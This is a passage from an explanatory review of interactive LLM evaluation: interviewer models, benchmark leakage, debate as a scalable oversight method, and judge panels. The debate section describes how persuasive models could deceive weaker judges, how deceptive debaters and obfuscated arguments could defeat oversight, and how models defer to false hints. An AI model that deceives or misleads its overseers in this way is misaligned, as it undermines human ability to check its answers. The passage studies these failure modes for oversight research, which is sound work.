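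In the leakage experiment, Yu and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 2 7B. They trained one only on ordinary chat conversations, and the other two also on the test questions and answers from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Test accuracy (%) | Interview score | Relevance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leaked questions | 52.8 | 66.3 | 84.4 |
| Leak during fine-tuning | 69.8 | 56.1 | 72.8 |
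| Leak during pre-training | 76.8 | 51.2 | 65.6 |

Training on leaked questions raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points and lowered the interview score by 10 to 15. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models memorised answers but gained no knowledge they could use elsewhere. The interview clearly did not reward memorisation, but a lack of new knowledge alone should have left the interview scores level. They fell, along with relevance, because the models trained on the leak tended to wander off topic or repeat themselves. The extra training had apparently made them worse at conversation in general.

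A large gap between test accuracy and interview score suggests leakage but doesn't prove it. Yi-6B, a small model, scored 71.5% on the Chinese exam C-Eval, about 20 points above GPT-3.5, but only 55.6 in the interviews, where GPT-3.5 scored 83.3. Yu and colleagues suspect leakage, but a model that knows the exam material well and converses badly would show the same gap.

Even a warning has some value, because other detectors can miss a leak entirely. Min-K% Prob, for example, checks how predictable the words of a test question are to the model. It separated leaked from unseen questions well when the leak occurred in pre-training (AUROC 0.89), but barely better than chance when it occurred in fine-tuning (0.54).

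### Rewritten questions and second chances

LLM-as-an-Interviewer rewrites questions differently depending on the subject. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the interviewer replaces numbers with unknowns, so that a cake recipe needs "y cups" of flour instead of 1.5. For DepthQA, which asks for explanations of scientific and mathematical topics, it writes a new question that the same reference solution can answer. The examinee then gets feedback on wrong or incomplete answers and tries again.

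The follow-up depends on how the examinee did. After a correct answer on MATH, the interviewer asks about a step in the solution. After repeated failure, it asks about the concept or wording that seems to have caused the trouble. On DepthQA, it asks about facts that the answer left out. At the end, a program compiles a report with the score at each attempt, the types of error with examples, and a summary of strengths and weaknesses. The report can show differences between models that a single accuracy figure would not. In the sample reports on MATH, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B have the same rate of calculation errors, 0.26, but Llama's rate of misread questions is 0.45 and GPT-4o's is 0.17.

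Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o interview six models on 500 MATH problems.

| Examinee | Static judging | First attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.553 | 0.444 | 0.636 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.454 | 0.303 | 0.483 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.398 | 0.254 | 0.552 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.222 | 0.128 | 0.300 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.162 | 0.082 | 0.346 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 0.140 | 0.088 | 0.348 |

Llama 3.1 70B starts behind the Qwen model and finishes ahead of it, because feedback led it to correct 40% of its wrong answers, compared with 26% for Qwen. This difference matters to someone who plans to check a model's work and send it back. The interviewer asks for another attempt only after a wrong answer, so scores cannot fall between attempts and the damage rate is zero by design. The gains therefore don't show whether the same feedback would spoil correct answers.

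### Why scores drop at the first attempt

On MATH, GPT-4o's score falls from 0.553 to 0.444 before it receives any feedback. Kim and colleagues also ran interviews on reasoning problems from the MINT benchmark, but kept the original wording. All six models scored the same on their first attempt as under static judging (0.753 for GPT-4o), so the fall on MATH comes mainly from rewriting the questions. Stricter marking may add a little, because the interviewer also checks the working, and GPT-3.5 reached the right answer through faulty steps in 3% of cases.

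The leakage test has the same explanation. Kim and colleagues trained versions of two small open models, OLMoE and Zephyr, on the MATH test set. The OLMoE models trained on this leaked data averaged a reported 0.69 under static judging (the paper's four static scores average 0.73) and 0.12 in the interview. OLMoE models without leaked data averaged 0.08 under static judging and 0.05 in the interview. Rewriting the questions removed most of the unfair advantage without any conversation, so an evaluator worried only about leakage could rewrite them and keep a static judge.

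The effect was weaker on DepthQA. Scores fell from 0.93 to 0.76 for OLMoE models with the leak, but only from 0.87 to 0.85 for Zephyr models with the leak. Zephyr's drop was small because the leak had raised its score only slightly, as versions without the leak already scored 0.84.

Rewriting can also make a question impossible to answer as intended, because the instructions for MATH tell the interviewer to remove data that the problem needs. One problem in the paper asks for the product of three whole numbers that satisfy an equation. The original equation contains 104, 468, 144 and 2006, and the answer is 936. The rewritten version replaces those four numbers with letters, so the best possible reply is a formula. Llama 3.1 70B first guessed that all three numbers were 1. It later attributed its success to the four original values, so they must have come up in between, presumably in the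 interviewer's feedback. If many problems went this way, the first attempt understates what the models can do, and part of the later improvement comes only from restoring the missing information.

### Length bias and repeated runs

Kim and colleagues also report that interviews reduce length bias. On DepthQA, static scores rose with answer length (correlation 0.371), and the correlation weakened with each attempt. But by the third attempt, all six models scored between 0.907 and 0.999. When nearly every answer gets close to full marks, there is little variation in scores for length to correlate with, so the weaker correlation doesn't show that the interviewer had become less biased toward long answers.

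The same ceiling may partly explain why DepthQA scores varied less across repeated runs by the final attempt. Over five runs, their standard deviation fell from 0.024 at the first attempt to 0.008 at the fifth. On MATH, where the models had plenty of room to improve, it rose from 0.036 to 0.070. The increase came from the harder problems, which the models only sometimes solved after feedback.

### When the interviewer plays a user or sets the difficulty

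An interviewer can also play someone who needs help. In *IQA-EVAL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) designed a method to replace costly human studies. A model tries to answer a multiple-choice question by asking an assistant smaller questions, then rates how helpful and fluent the assistant was. Here the score measures how useful the assistant is to its user.

When GPT-3.5 played the user and rated its own conversations, its helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.62 with those of people who had talked to the same assistants. When it rated real people's conversations, the correlation was only 0.31. The higher figure is therefore weak evidence that the model can tell what a person found helpful.

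A simulated user may also need less help than a person. When the assistant was text-babbage-001, a weak early model, people chose the right answer 52% of the time and GPT-4, as the simulated user, did so 83% of the time. GPT-4 could probably have answered many of the questions without help. Li and colleagues found that rankings by helpfulness differed from rankings by accuracy. On one set of ambiguous questions, Llama 2 7B had the highest helpfulness rating, though users got more right with GPT-4 as the assistant. But the stronger assistants' ratings on that set were mostly between 4.9 and 5 out of 5, so their order means little.

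Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argued in *JudgeAgent* that KIEval and LLM-as-an-Interviewer stay too close to a single question and don't match its difficulty to the examinee. Their interviewer draws related material from a store of reference texts and sets the difficulty by the examinee's running average score. A correct answer earns 1 point on an easy question, 1.5 on a medium one and 2 on a hard one. The next question is easy if the average is 0.5 or less, medium if it is above 0.5 but no more than 1, and hard if it is above 1. After three medium questions, for example, one right answer leads to an easy question, two to a medium one and three to a hard one.

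To check whether the interview had found real gaps, Shi and colleagues turned its findings into suggestions, gave them to the examinee and repeated the original questions. On MedQA, a medical exam, GPT-4.1's score rose from 85.0% to 92.4%. It corrected 51% of its wrong answers and changed 0.2% of its right answers to wrong ones. On MultiHop-RAG, where each question draws on several documents, Qwen3's score rose from 63.7% to 70.1%. It corrected 48% of its wrong answers but changed 17% of its right answers to wrong ones. The paper reports lower rates for these changes because it divides by all questions. The model that wrote the suggestions had already seen the questions, so the suggestions may have raised the scores by pointing towards the answers, even if the diagnosis of the examinee's gaps was poor.

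### Can interviews with different questions be compared?

Follow-up questions depend on a model's earlier answers, so one model may face a harder test than another. Oral exams for people have the same weakness. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), which describes spoken exams at New York University's business school, notes that reliability is less of a concern when examiners share a rubric and set their criteria in advance. Interviewers of models can do the same. Kim and colleagues gave every examinee the same rewritten opening questions, so the first-attempt scores are comparable even if the later ones are not.

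Even with a shared rubric, an interviewer can ask some models harder questions than others. Kim and colleagues compared their interviewer with MT-Bench, which asks every model the same second question. Their interviewer's second question built on the previous answer in 54 of 80 cases for GPT-4o, but in only 44 of 80 for Qwen2.5-Math, the weakest model, which more often got a new topic. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4o led Qwen by 5.6 points on the fixed second questions and by 3.6 on the adaptive ones. Some of the fixed questions were unfair to Qwen, since a model that has failed to propose four headlines can't revise the second of them. But the adaptive questions may also have been easier, and the scores alone can't show how much each effect narrowed the gap.

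Interview scores also depend on the evaluator. When Yu and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate KIEval interviews in place of GPT-4, the three examined models ranked in the same order, but GPT-3.5's lead over Llama 2 70B shrank from 11.4 points to 2.3. Interview scores are safest for ranking models that had the same interviewer and evaluator.

### When feedback gives the answer away

In LLM-as-an-Interviewer, the interviewer withholds the solution but is instructed to give more specific hints after each failure. One sample hint is to evaluate the power first and then subtract, which is most of the method. Even telling the examinee only that its answer is wrong helps, and on a yes-or-no question it reveals the correct answer. A comparison run in which the interviewer says only "wrong, try again" would show how much the hints add.

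One remedy is to keep each attempt's score separate, as Kim and colleagues do. Another is to give less credit for knowledge shown only with help. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) does this in a typed exam for students. A hidden evaluator has the reference answers and the rubric. The interviewer sees only the conversation and a note on what to ask next, so it has no reference answer to leak. Students earn full credit for a point they make after a general prompt, partial credit if they needed a specific question, and none for repeating what the interviewer supplied.

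Challen and Zilles tested the system on 11 simulated students, including one that tried to extract the answers and one that confidently made things up. Models playing ignorant students kept revealing knowledge they were supposed to lack, so the researchers invented a scientific procedure that no model could have seen in training. After revisions, all 11 received the intended grade. Use in a small university course still exposed a weakness, and the researchers concluded that they needed to do more to ensure that students got credit only for their own ideas.

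A model that improves after a hint may simply be accepting whatever the interviewer proposes. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on three clinical benchmarks in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*. Models that had first declined to answer switched to correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate, up to 50%. An interviewer could test for this by occasionally offering a false hint. Guo and colleagues also found that spreading the answer options over several turns lowered accuracy, so a poor interview score may partly reflect trouble with long conversations.

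### When the interviewer is wrong

In LLM-as-an-Interviewer, four of the paper's authors checked GPT-4o's work as the interviewer. It rewrote questions properly in 89.5% of cases, gave sound feedback in 85.8% and asked suitable follow-ups in 93.8%, for an overall error rate of about 10%. The corresponding success rates for Llama 3.1 8B were 73%, 58% and 62%. When GPT-4o gave faulty feedback, it sometimes criticised a correct step, repeated an earlier comment, or treated the reference solution as the only valid method.

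If these errors were independent, the share of interviews with correct feedback throughout would drop by about 9% by the second turn and 18% by the third, but Kim and colleagues measured drops of 1.6% and 4%. The errors cluster in the same interviews, so they distort averages over hundreds of questions less than they distort the record of any one interview. A stronger interviewer should make fewer errors, but interviews are already expensive. At GPT-4 Turbo prices, an interview cost about 7 cents, compared with 1 cent for a static verdict.

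In the printed interview about the three whole numbers, a follow-up question exposed an error that the interviewer then missed. After Llama 3.1 70B had reached the right answer, GPT-4o asked how to find a, b and c from ab = 52, ac = 234 and bc = 72. Llama divided 234 by 52 and got 9/4 instead of 9/2. That led it to b² = 32, from which it concluded that b = 4. The value is correct but does not follow from the calculation, and an interview should expose this kind of gap. GPT-4o called the explanation generally correct, objected to a multiplication by 2 that does not appear in the printed reply, and asked for a clearer version. Llama then repeated the same mistake. A separate evaluator reading the transcript, as in KIEval, would have had another chance to catch it.

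## Debate between opposing sides before a judge

In a debate, two advocates argue for different candidate answers, and a judge that takes no part in the argument picks the winner. Unlike an interviewer, the judge doesn't have to think of the right questions itself, because each advocate gains by finding flaws in the other's answer.

### Why the true answer should win

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game between two models as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Both models see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A person then decides which model said the most true and useful things.

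The argument for debate starts from the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Someone defending a false answer has to keep it consistent with everything the judge might check, while an opponent needs only one inconsistency. The argument also assumes that the opponent will find an inconsistency and raise it, because doing so wins the debate, and that the judge can check it without redoing the whole problem. If all of this holds, telling the truth is the best strategy for both sides, and a judge can reach correct verdicts on questions it could not have answered alone.

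Irving and colleagues treated the first premise as something to test. Later that year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) questioned whether lying is still harder when statements are difficult to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than them at persuasion and deception.

In the original debate game, both sides can give the same answer, so neither has to lie. When the judge must choose between two existing candidate answers, one advocate has to defend the worse one.

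### Narrowing the dispute to one step

In the shop example, one advocate defends the long answer, in which the price returns to 100, and the other defends "4% lower". Both accept that the price started at 100 and rose to 120, so they must disagree about the cut. The first says it takes off 20, and the second says 24. The judge only has to work out 20% of 120 and can ignore the long answer's three well-made paragraphs.

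Debate saves the judge more work on longer problems. Suppose the shop changes its price 16 times and the advocates disagree about the final price. Each states the price after the eighth change. If the two figures match, the dispute is about the last eight changes, and if they differ, it is about the first eight. Three more such questions narrow the dispute to a single change, so the judge checks one calculation instead of 16. With 1,000 changes, ten questions would be enough.

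Irving and colleagues also proved a general result. Let H be the judge, an algorithm that reads the question q and all the statements and then accepts or rejects the first debater's answer. With perfect play, the first debater wins if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = accept.

The first debater can force a win if it has an opening statement that leaves it with a winning response to whatever the opponent replies, and so on to the end of the debate. Suppose the judge is limited to polynomial time, so its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can use debate to decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Without an opponent, the same judge can only handle problems in NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. Most computer scientists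 believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy, since real models don't play perfectly. The honest side might also need an exponential amount of computation to work out what to say. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

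Halving works for the shop because one false step ruins the whole calculation, but an advocate who finds a wrong date in an essay hasn't shown that the rival essay is better. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that debate follows one line of argument while many judgments depend on several. They suggested that one side could summarise the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary, but they weren't sure this would work in general.

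The only experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the image and revealed six of its pixels, one at a time, to a classifier acting as judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 74.4% of the time with pixels chosen by the debaters. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% if the lying debater had to name its false digit at the start. A judge gets the same protection when the candidate answers exist before the debate, because a debater can't change its answer halfway through.

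### Debating a story that the judge cannot read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known test with language models. The test used hard questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, and paired each correct answer with the most tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, the two answers and the debate. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text.

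The study compared debate with direct judging, in which the judge had no help, and with consultancy, in which a single advocate argued for an assigned answer and the judge questioned the advocate. The assigned answer was wrong half the time. Debate and consultancy each ran for three rounds, with the same limit of 900 words in total.

| What the judge had | LLM judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
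| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

An LLM judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between knowing nothing about the story and reading it. The test with people used only 47 questions, but debate also did better when LLM judges answered 400.

Consultancy is easy to beat. A judge that always believed the consultant would score 50%, and the LLM judge did little better. In ordinary use, a model that gives a single answer is right far more than half the time. If it were right 90% of the time, a judge that always believed it would score 90%.

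People who could question the debaters were no more accurate than people who only read the transcript, and LLM judges became less accurate when a model questioned the debaters. LLM judges did best after one or two rounds of debate, and weaker LLM judges became less accurate with more rounds.

These results help to explain why earlier studies with human debaters disagreed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes one group that found no benefit from short debates and another that found a clear benefit on the same kind of question. The second group credited its longer debates, the judge's freedom to ask questions, and the fact that its judges could not read the story at all, whereas the first group's judges could read it briefly. Khan and colleagues' results count against the first two explanations, at least for LLM debaters, which leaves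 the third, the gap in knowledge between debaters and judge.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of tasks, using judges that were weaker models than the debaters. Debate again beat consultancy, and there was some evidence that judges became more accurate as debaters became stronger. But the researchers noted that consultancy is probably a weak baseline. They wrote that it would have been better evidence if judges had scored significantly higher with debate than without the article, or as high as judges who could read it, but they found neither result.

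Both studies used models that are now old, but their comparison with consultancy is still used. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge facing a consultant. It also reports that many of the judges' errors in the earlier experiments with people happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

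### When the judge can read everything

An evaluator grading an answer can usually show the judge all of it, so the debaters have no hidden text to reveal. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, tested debate under these conditions. The task was to decide whether a model's response contained an error, such as a maths problem that broke one of the requirements set for it. They used six pairs of models, drawn from systems including GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-R1.

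The researchers measured F2, a version of the F1 score that gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall).

The score weights recall more heavily than precision, so a judge with 80% precision and 40% recall scores 0.44, while one with 40% precision and 80% recall scores 0.67. For four of the six model pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points (out of 100) lower than the better model in the pair did alone.

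F2 penalizes false alarms only lightly. If half of the responses contained errors, a judge that flagged every response would score 0.83. A lower F2 therefore doesn't always mean more wrong verdicts. But recall fell sharply on the three pairs that Chen and colleagues describe in detail, so the debates led judges to miss more errors. The judge was also a copy of one of the debaters, and a neutral third model might have done better.

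Chen and colleagues explain the failure by arguing, as Tran and Kiela do, that a transcript helps an ideal judge only if it adds information beyond the question and the answer. In the QuALITY experiment, the transcript contained passages from a story that the judge had never seen. In error detection, the judge already has all the text, so any new information must come from what the debaters know or work out.

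The two models often made different mistakes, so a perfect way of combining their verdicts would have removed between 18% and 77% of the better model's errors. Competition between them did not produce this improvement. An advocate rewarded only for winning will argue for its side whether or not it is right, and a judge who expects this has good reason to ignore it. If the judge ignores the arguments, the advocates gain nothing by making them informative. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. It is the worst case, and Chen and colleagues accept that the 2024 experiments reached a better equilibrium.

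Real judges may believe misleading arguments, which is worse than ignoring them. In the transcripts, debaters misread the task's requirements to suit their side and called sound responses "fundamentally flawed". Chen and colleagues then told the debaters to add missing evidence, concede good points and check their own claims, and a program verified their quotations. This version beat the better single model on average across the six pairs, though not on every pair. Their proof that cooperation is at least as good as competition assumes that the debaters try to inform the judge, which a prompt can't guarantee.

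### A critic and a defender

Debate can still help when every model has read the same text. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a critic argues that a response is unsafe, a defender argues that the critic is wrong or exaggerating, and a judge scores the response. The two sides argue over one response rather than each defending a different one. The 11,100 responses, all labelled by people, came from attempts to trick models into giving harmful help. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, played all three roles.

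| Rounds of debate | Agreement with human labels (Cohen's kappa) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.696 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.714 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.733 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.726 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.722 | 1.13 |

The row with no debate used the same model and the same choice of safety issues, so the comparison isolates the debate's effect fairly well. The first round produced about three quarters of the gain, and agreement fell slightly after the third round. Because the advocates were copies of the judge, the gain must have come from the extra computation or from drawing the judge's attention to the right details, such as a harmful instruction buried in a role-play. A judge reasoning alone for as long might have gained as much, but the experiment did not test this.

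GPT-4o scored 0.759 on the same responses with a single prompt. Debate therefore brought the small judge's score close to the larger model's, but not above it. Debate cost 46% as much as GPT-4o per response at mid-2025 prices.

### Debates built to score answers

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) presents a system for choosing the better of two open-ended answers. In its one-round form, three advocates for each answer write separate defences, which a program combines into one. In its longer form, each answer has a single advocate, and the two respond to each other and to a judge's feedback for up to five rounds. The debate stops early if the gap between the judge's scores stabilises or if the text exceeds a token budget. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average.

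In both forms, five jurors then read the transcript and vote independently. Each plays a different character, such as a retired ethics professor or a technology entrepreneur. The judge's scores only break ties. GPT-4 Turbo filled every role in the main tests, which measured how often the verdict matched a human preference.

| Method | MT-Bench | AlignBench | AUTO-J | Tokens per verdict (MT-Bench) |
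|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 68.0% | 70.3% | 850 |
| ChatEval | 78.2% | 75.1% | 76.5% | 2,800 |
| D3, one round | 85.1% | 82.3% | 83.9% | 3,050 |
| D3, several rounds | 86.3% | 83.5% | 85.2% | 4,650 |

Debate may have contributed none of the large gain over a single judge. Harrasse and colleagues also tested the one-round form on MT-Bench with fewer jurors and without the characters. One plain juror scored 72.5%, the same as a single judge with no debate. Five plain jurors scored 81.3%, and five jurors with characters scored 85.1%. Either the single juror read the advocates' arguments and they made no difference to its accuracy, or it did not read them and the study has no test that separates the effect of the arguments from the effect of the voting.

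The single-judge baseline also looks low, since Zheng and colleagues reported more than 80% agreement for GPT-4 on MT-Bench. The two studies may have treated ties differently, though. D3's one-round form scored 85.1% overall, which is hard to reconcile with its scores of 80.6% on objective tasks and 80.9% on subjective ones.

Harrasse and colleagues try to prove that several advocates per side separate good answers from bad ones better than one does. They assume that arguments for the better answer tend to score higher, and that each side keeps its best-scoring argument. These assumptions aren't enough, because extra advocates also give the wrong side more chances to find an argument that scores well. Suppose that every argument for the better answer scores 10, while an argument for the worse one scores 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. With one advocate per side, the average gap is 5 points.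 With three, the worse answer gets at least one 10 in seven cases out of eight, and the average gap shrinks to 1.25.

*Auto-Arena* (2024) ranks models by having them debate in pairs. One model writes the questions, two candidates answer them and then challenge each other over several rounds, and a committee of LLM judges picks the winner. Using fresh questions reduces the risk of benchmark leakage. Adding the exchanges between candidates raised the Spearman correlation with human preferences by 5%. Discussion among the judges raised their agreement with one another by 11%, though judges can agree on a wrong verdict.

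Some candidates planned tactics or learned from their opponents during these exchanges. Auto-Arena therefore partly measures debating skill, so a model could rank above one that writes better answers. The higher correlation suggests that this skill roughly matches what people prefer in a model, but it doesn't show that the winner of any one exchange gave the better answer.

### When the wrong side argues better

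Training models to be persuasive may also train them to deceive. Khan and colleagues tested this concern by having each advocate write several versions of an argument and submit the one that another model rated most persuasive. The judge became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were. In debates, the added persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more than the other side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports a similar benefit from training debaters to win.

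This is good evidence that truth has the advantage, but the models assigned wrong answers may not have argued for them as well as they could. Khan and colleagues noticed that models often conceded when defending a wrong answer. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing wrong answers that were easier to defend. The models' training had also inclined them to be honest, and the researchers said it was unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

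Truth can also lose to skill. Khan and colleagues rated debaters on the Elo scale from chess, in which a side rated E₁ beats one rated E₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Suppose, as an invented example, that having the correct answer is worth 100 points. The correct side then wins 64% of the time when the debaters are equally strong, but only 36% of the time when the opposing debater is 200 points stronger. Using the same model on both sides avoids most of this problem, but Auto-Arena can't do this because it is meant to compare different models.

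A wrong argument can also be too long to refute. An advocate for the long answer about the shop might add sales tax, rounding rules and a loyalty discount until the calculation had hundreds of plausible steps. The opponent might know that the conclusion is false but not where the mistake is. Halving the dispute doesn't help if the opponent can't tell which half contains the error. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites theoretical work from 2025 on the conditions under which debate can withstand it.

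A model judge's confidence is a poor guide to whether its verdict is reliable. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was consistently overconfident as a judge. It sometimes remained more than 98% confident even when swapping the positions of the two answers reversed its verdict. Human judges were underconfident, but their confidence helped identify reliable verdicts. When the researchers kept only the debates in which the human judge was at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94%.

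*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) compared debaters' confidence with the quality of their reasoning. GPT-4o mini, as the supporter, argued for a range of scores for an essay, and then, as the critic, challenged that argument. The researchers measured confidence by the probability the model gave each token it wrote, and GPT-5 mini rated the reasoning. The average correlation between confidence and reasoning quality was 0.335 for the supporter and 0.177 for the critic. Both figures are probably too high, because they use whichever of many confidence measures worked best.

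The reported results compare the debaters' confidence with another model's ratings, not with the essays' true scores, so they don't show whether confident debaters were right more often. Confidence predicted serious failures, such as invented evidence, better for the supporter (AUROC 0.80) than for the critic (0.63). A program that discarded low-confidence arguments would therefore be less reliable for the critic, whose job is to find the flaws.

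### Quotations, swapped sides and trained judges

Verified quotations seem to be the best defence against a debater who argues persuasively for the wrong answer. In an experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges were less accurate with only the arguments than with both arguments and quotations, and most accurate with only the quotations. The arguments therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one, and most of the benefit of debate in that experiment came from showing the judge parts of the story.

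But a genuine quotation can still mislead if an advocate leaves out the next sentence or misinterprets it. A calculator could settle the dispute about 20% of 120, but a model that relies on a fact it learnt in training may have no source to quote.

To control for unequal skill, the evaluator runs the debate twice, and the advocates swap answers for the second run. If the same answer wins both times, the verdict probably doesn't depend on which advocate was better. If the same advocate wins both times, the verdict reflects skill, and the evaluator should record a tie. Irving and colleagues similarly suggested offsetting any advantage in speaking first by holding two debates, so that each side opens once. Both remedies double the number of debates, and neither helps when the wrong answer is easier to defend than the right one.

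Judges can also learn from past debates. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 569 examples from debates between people. It became more accurate when trained to give only the correct answer, but less accurate when trained to imitate the human judges' reasoning. Putting two to four solved examples in the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by about 6 points but had no effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Such training needs debates with known answers, and a judge trained on arguments about short stories may not recognise a misleading argument about a proof.

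When there is no answer key, Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for its opinion after each statement. If the judge still sides with whoever has just spoken as the debate nears its end, the debate has not settled the question.

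## Panels of judges that discuss their scores

The judges in a panel have no side to defend, unlike the advocates in a debate, and they can revise their verdicts after reading one another's. A program then combines the final scores, usually by averaging or majority vote.

Suppose one judge gives the long answer about the shop 8 out of 10 and the short one 4, because the long answer explains its steps. Another judge works through the sum, finds that the short answer is right and the long one wrong, and gives the long answer 2 and the short one 9. If the first judge reads the second's reasons and checks the sum, the panel's scores improve. But the second judge might decide that it scored a clear explanation too low, and the panel would lose its correct verdict.

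### ChatEval and the case for roles

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) models its panel on human evaluation, where several people often rate the same text because one rater may be biased or erratic. Each judge gets the same question, answers and instructions, but a different role, such as a critic or a member of the general public. The judges can speak in turn, speak at the same time so that order has no effect, or speak at the same time and then read a summary by another model. They don't have to reach a consensus.

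The main test used 80 open-ended questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B, an early open model. Three people had compared each pair, and their majority view was the label. With a panel of two judges and two turns of discussion, agreement with the label rose from 53.8% to 60.0% when ChatGPT played both judges, and from 61.3% to 63.8% when GPT-4 did. The individual human raters averaged 71.7% agreement.

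Those gains amount to five of the 80 questions for the ChatGPT panel and two for the GPT-4 panel. Even if the ChatGPT panel corrected five verdicts and spoiled none, five changes would all go the same way by chance about 6% of the time. For the GPT-4 panel's two changes, the figure would be 50%. The test is therefore weak evidence that discussion helped ChatGPT and almost no evidence that it helped GPT-4.

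Chan and colleagues also compared scores for chatbot replies with human ratings. With GPT-4 as the model, the panel's scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.684 with the human ratings, compared with 0.588 for G-Eval, an earlier method that uses a single judge. But a single GPT-4 judge with ChatEval's prompt reached 0.658, so most of the gain came from the better prompt and 0.026 came from discussion. The panel did worse than this single judge on one of the four qualities rated, whether a reply was grounded in facts (0.722 compared with 0.774).

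When Chan and colleagues gave both ChatGPT judges the same role, the panel was no real improvement on a single judge. They concluded that different roles are essential. They based this on the same 80 questions, but it is plausible because two copies of a model with identical instructions will probably notice the same things.

ChatEval also agreed with human preferences more often than a single judge did on all three datasets in the D3 tests.

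### Verdicts that change for no good reason

Ma and colleagues tested whether a panel smooths out the quirks of its members, using the critic-and-judge panel described earlier on 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 439 pairs from a set built from user feedback. They changed the prompt in a way that should not affect which answer is better, reran the whole panel, and measured the consistency rate, which is the share of final verdicts that stayed the same.

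They used four changes, each associated with a known bias. They swapped the order of the answers, replaced one answer with a longer version, added a statement that most people prefer one of the answers, or told the models to reason through the task before judging. The results below are for the MT-Bench pairs, with a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as the judge and DeepSeek-V3 as the critic.

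| Change to the prompt | Before discussion | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped order | 0.772 | 0.594 | 0.598 | 0.617 |
| Longer version of one answer | 0.736 | 0.640 | 0.656 | 0.644 |
| Claim about what most people prefer | 0.728 | 0.642 | 0.660 | 0.675 |
| Instruction to reason first | 0.795 | 0.644 | 0.640 | 0.646 |

Before any discussion, about 370 of the 480 verdicts stayed the same when the order of the answers changed. After one round with the critic, only 285 did, and two more rounds raised that number by about 11.

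This was the largest fall for swapped order on MT-Bench, but consistency fell in the first round for all nine judge-critic pairs, on both datasets and for all four changes. It fell by about 8 percentage points on average and did not change significantly overall after the first round. The size of the fall depended greatly on the critic. With Llama 3.3 70B as critic, the same judge's consistency under swapped order fell only from 0.772 to 0.754.

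Ma and colleagues' results show that discussion makes verdicts less stable, but there are two reasons to doubt their conclusion that it amplifies bias.

One is the critic's instructions, which told it to look for weaknesses, biases and gaps, and to make at least two critical points about each evaluation. The researchers strengthened these instructions because smaller models did not criticise consistently. A judge that faces objections to every verdict, good or bad, has more occasions to change it, so a critic that was free to agree might have caused less damage.

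The other is that the consistency rate counts changes in any direction. It falls when a judge has position bias and favours, say, whichever answer comes first, but also when an unstable judge changes its verdict after a small alteration without favouring either position. Suppose 13% of a single judge's verdicts and 28% of a panel's flip at random. Two runs then give the same verdict if neither or both have flipped, which happens 77% of the time for the judge and 60% for the panel. These invented flip rates produce a fall very close to the measured one in the top row, without any position bias.

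A better control would be to reword the prompt without changing its meaning and count how often the verdict changes. Running the same prompt twice would not be enough, because the models ran with almost no randomness. Researchers could also check whether the changed verdicts favour one position, as Norman and colleagues did with single judges. The test with reasoning is even harder to interpret, because a judge that reasons first may change its verdict after finding a mistake.

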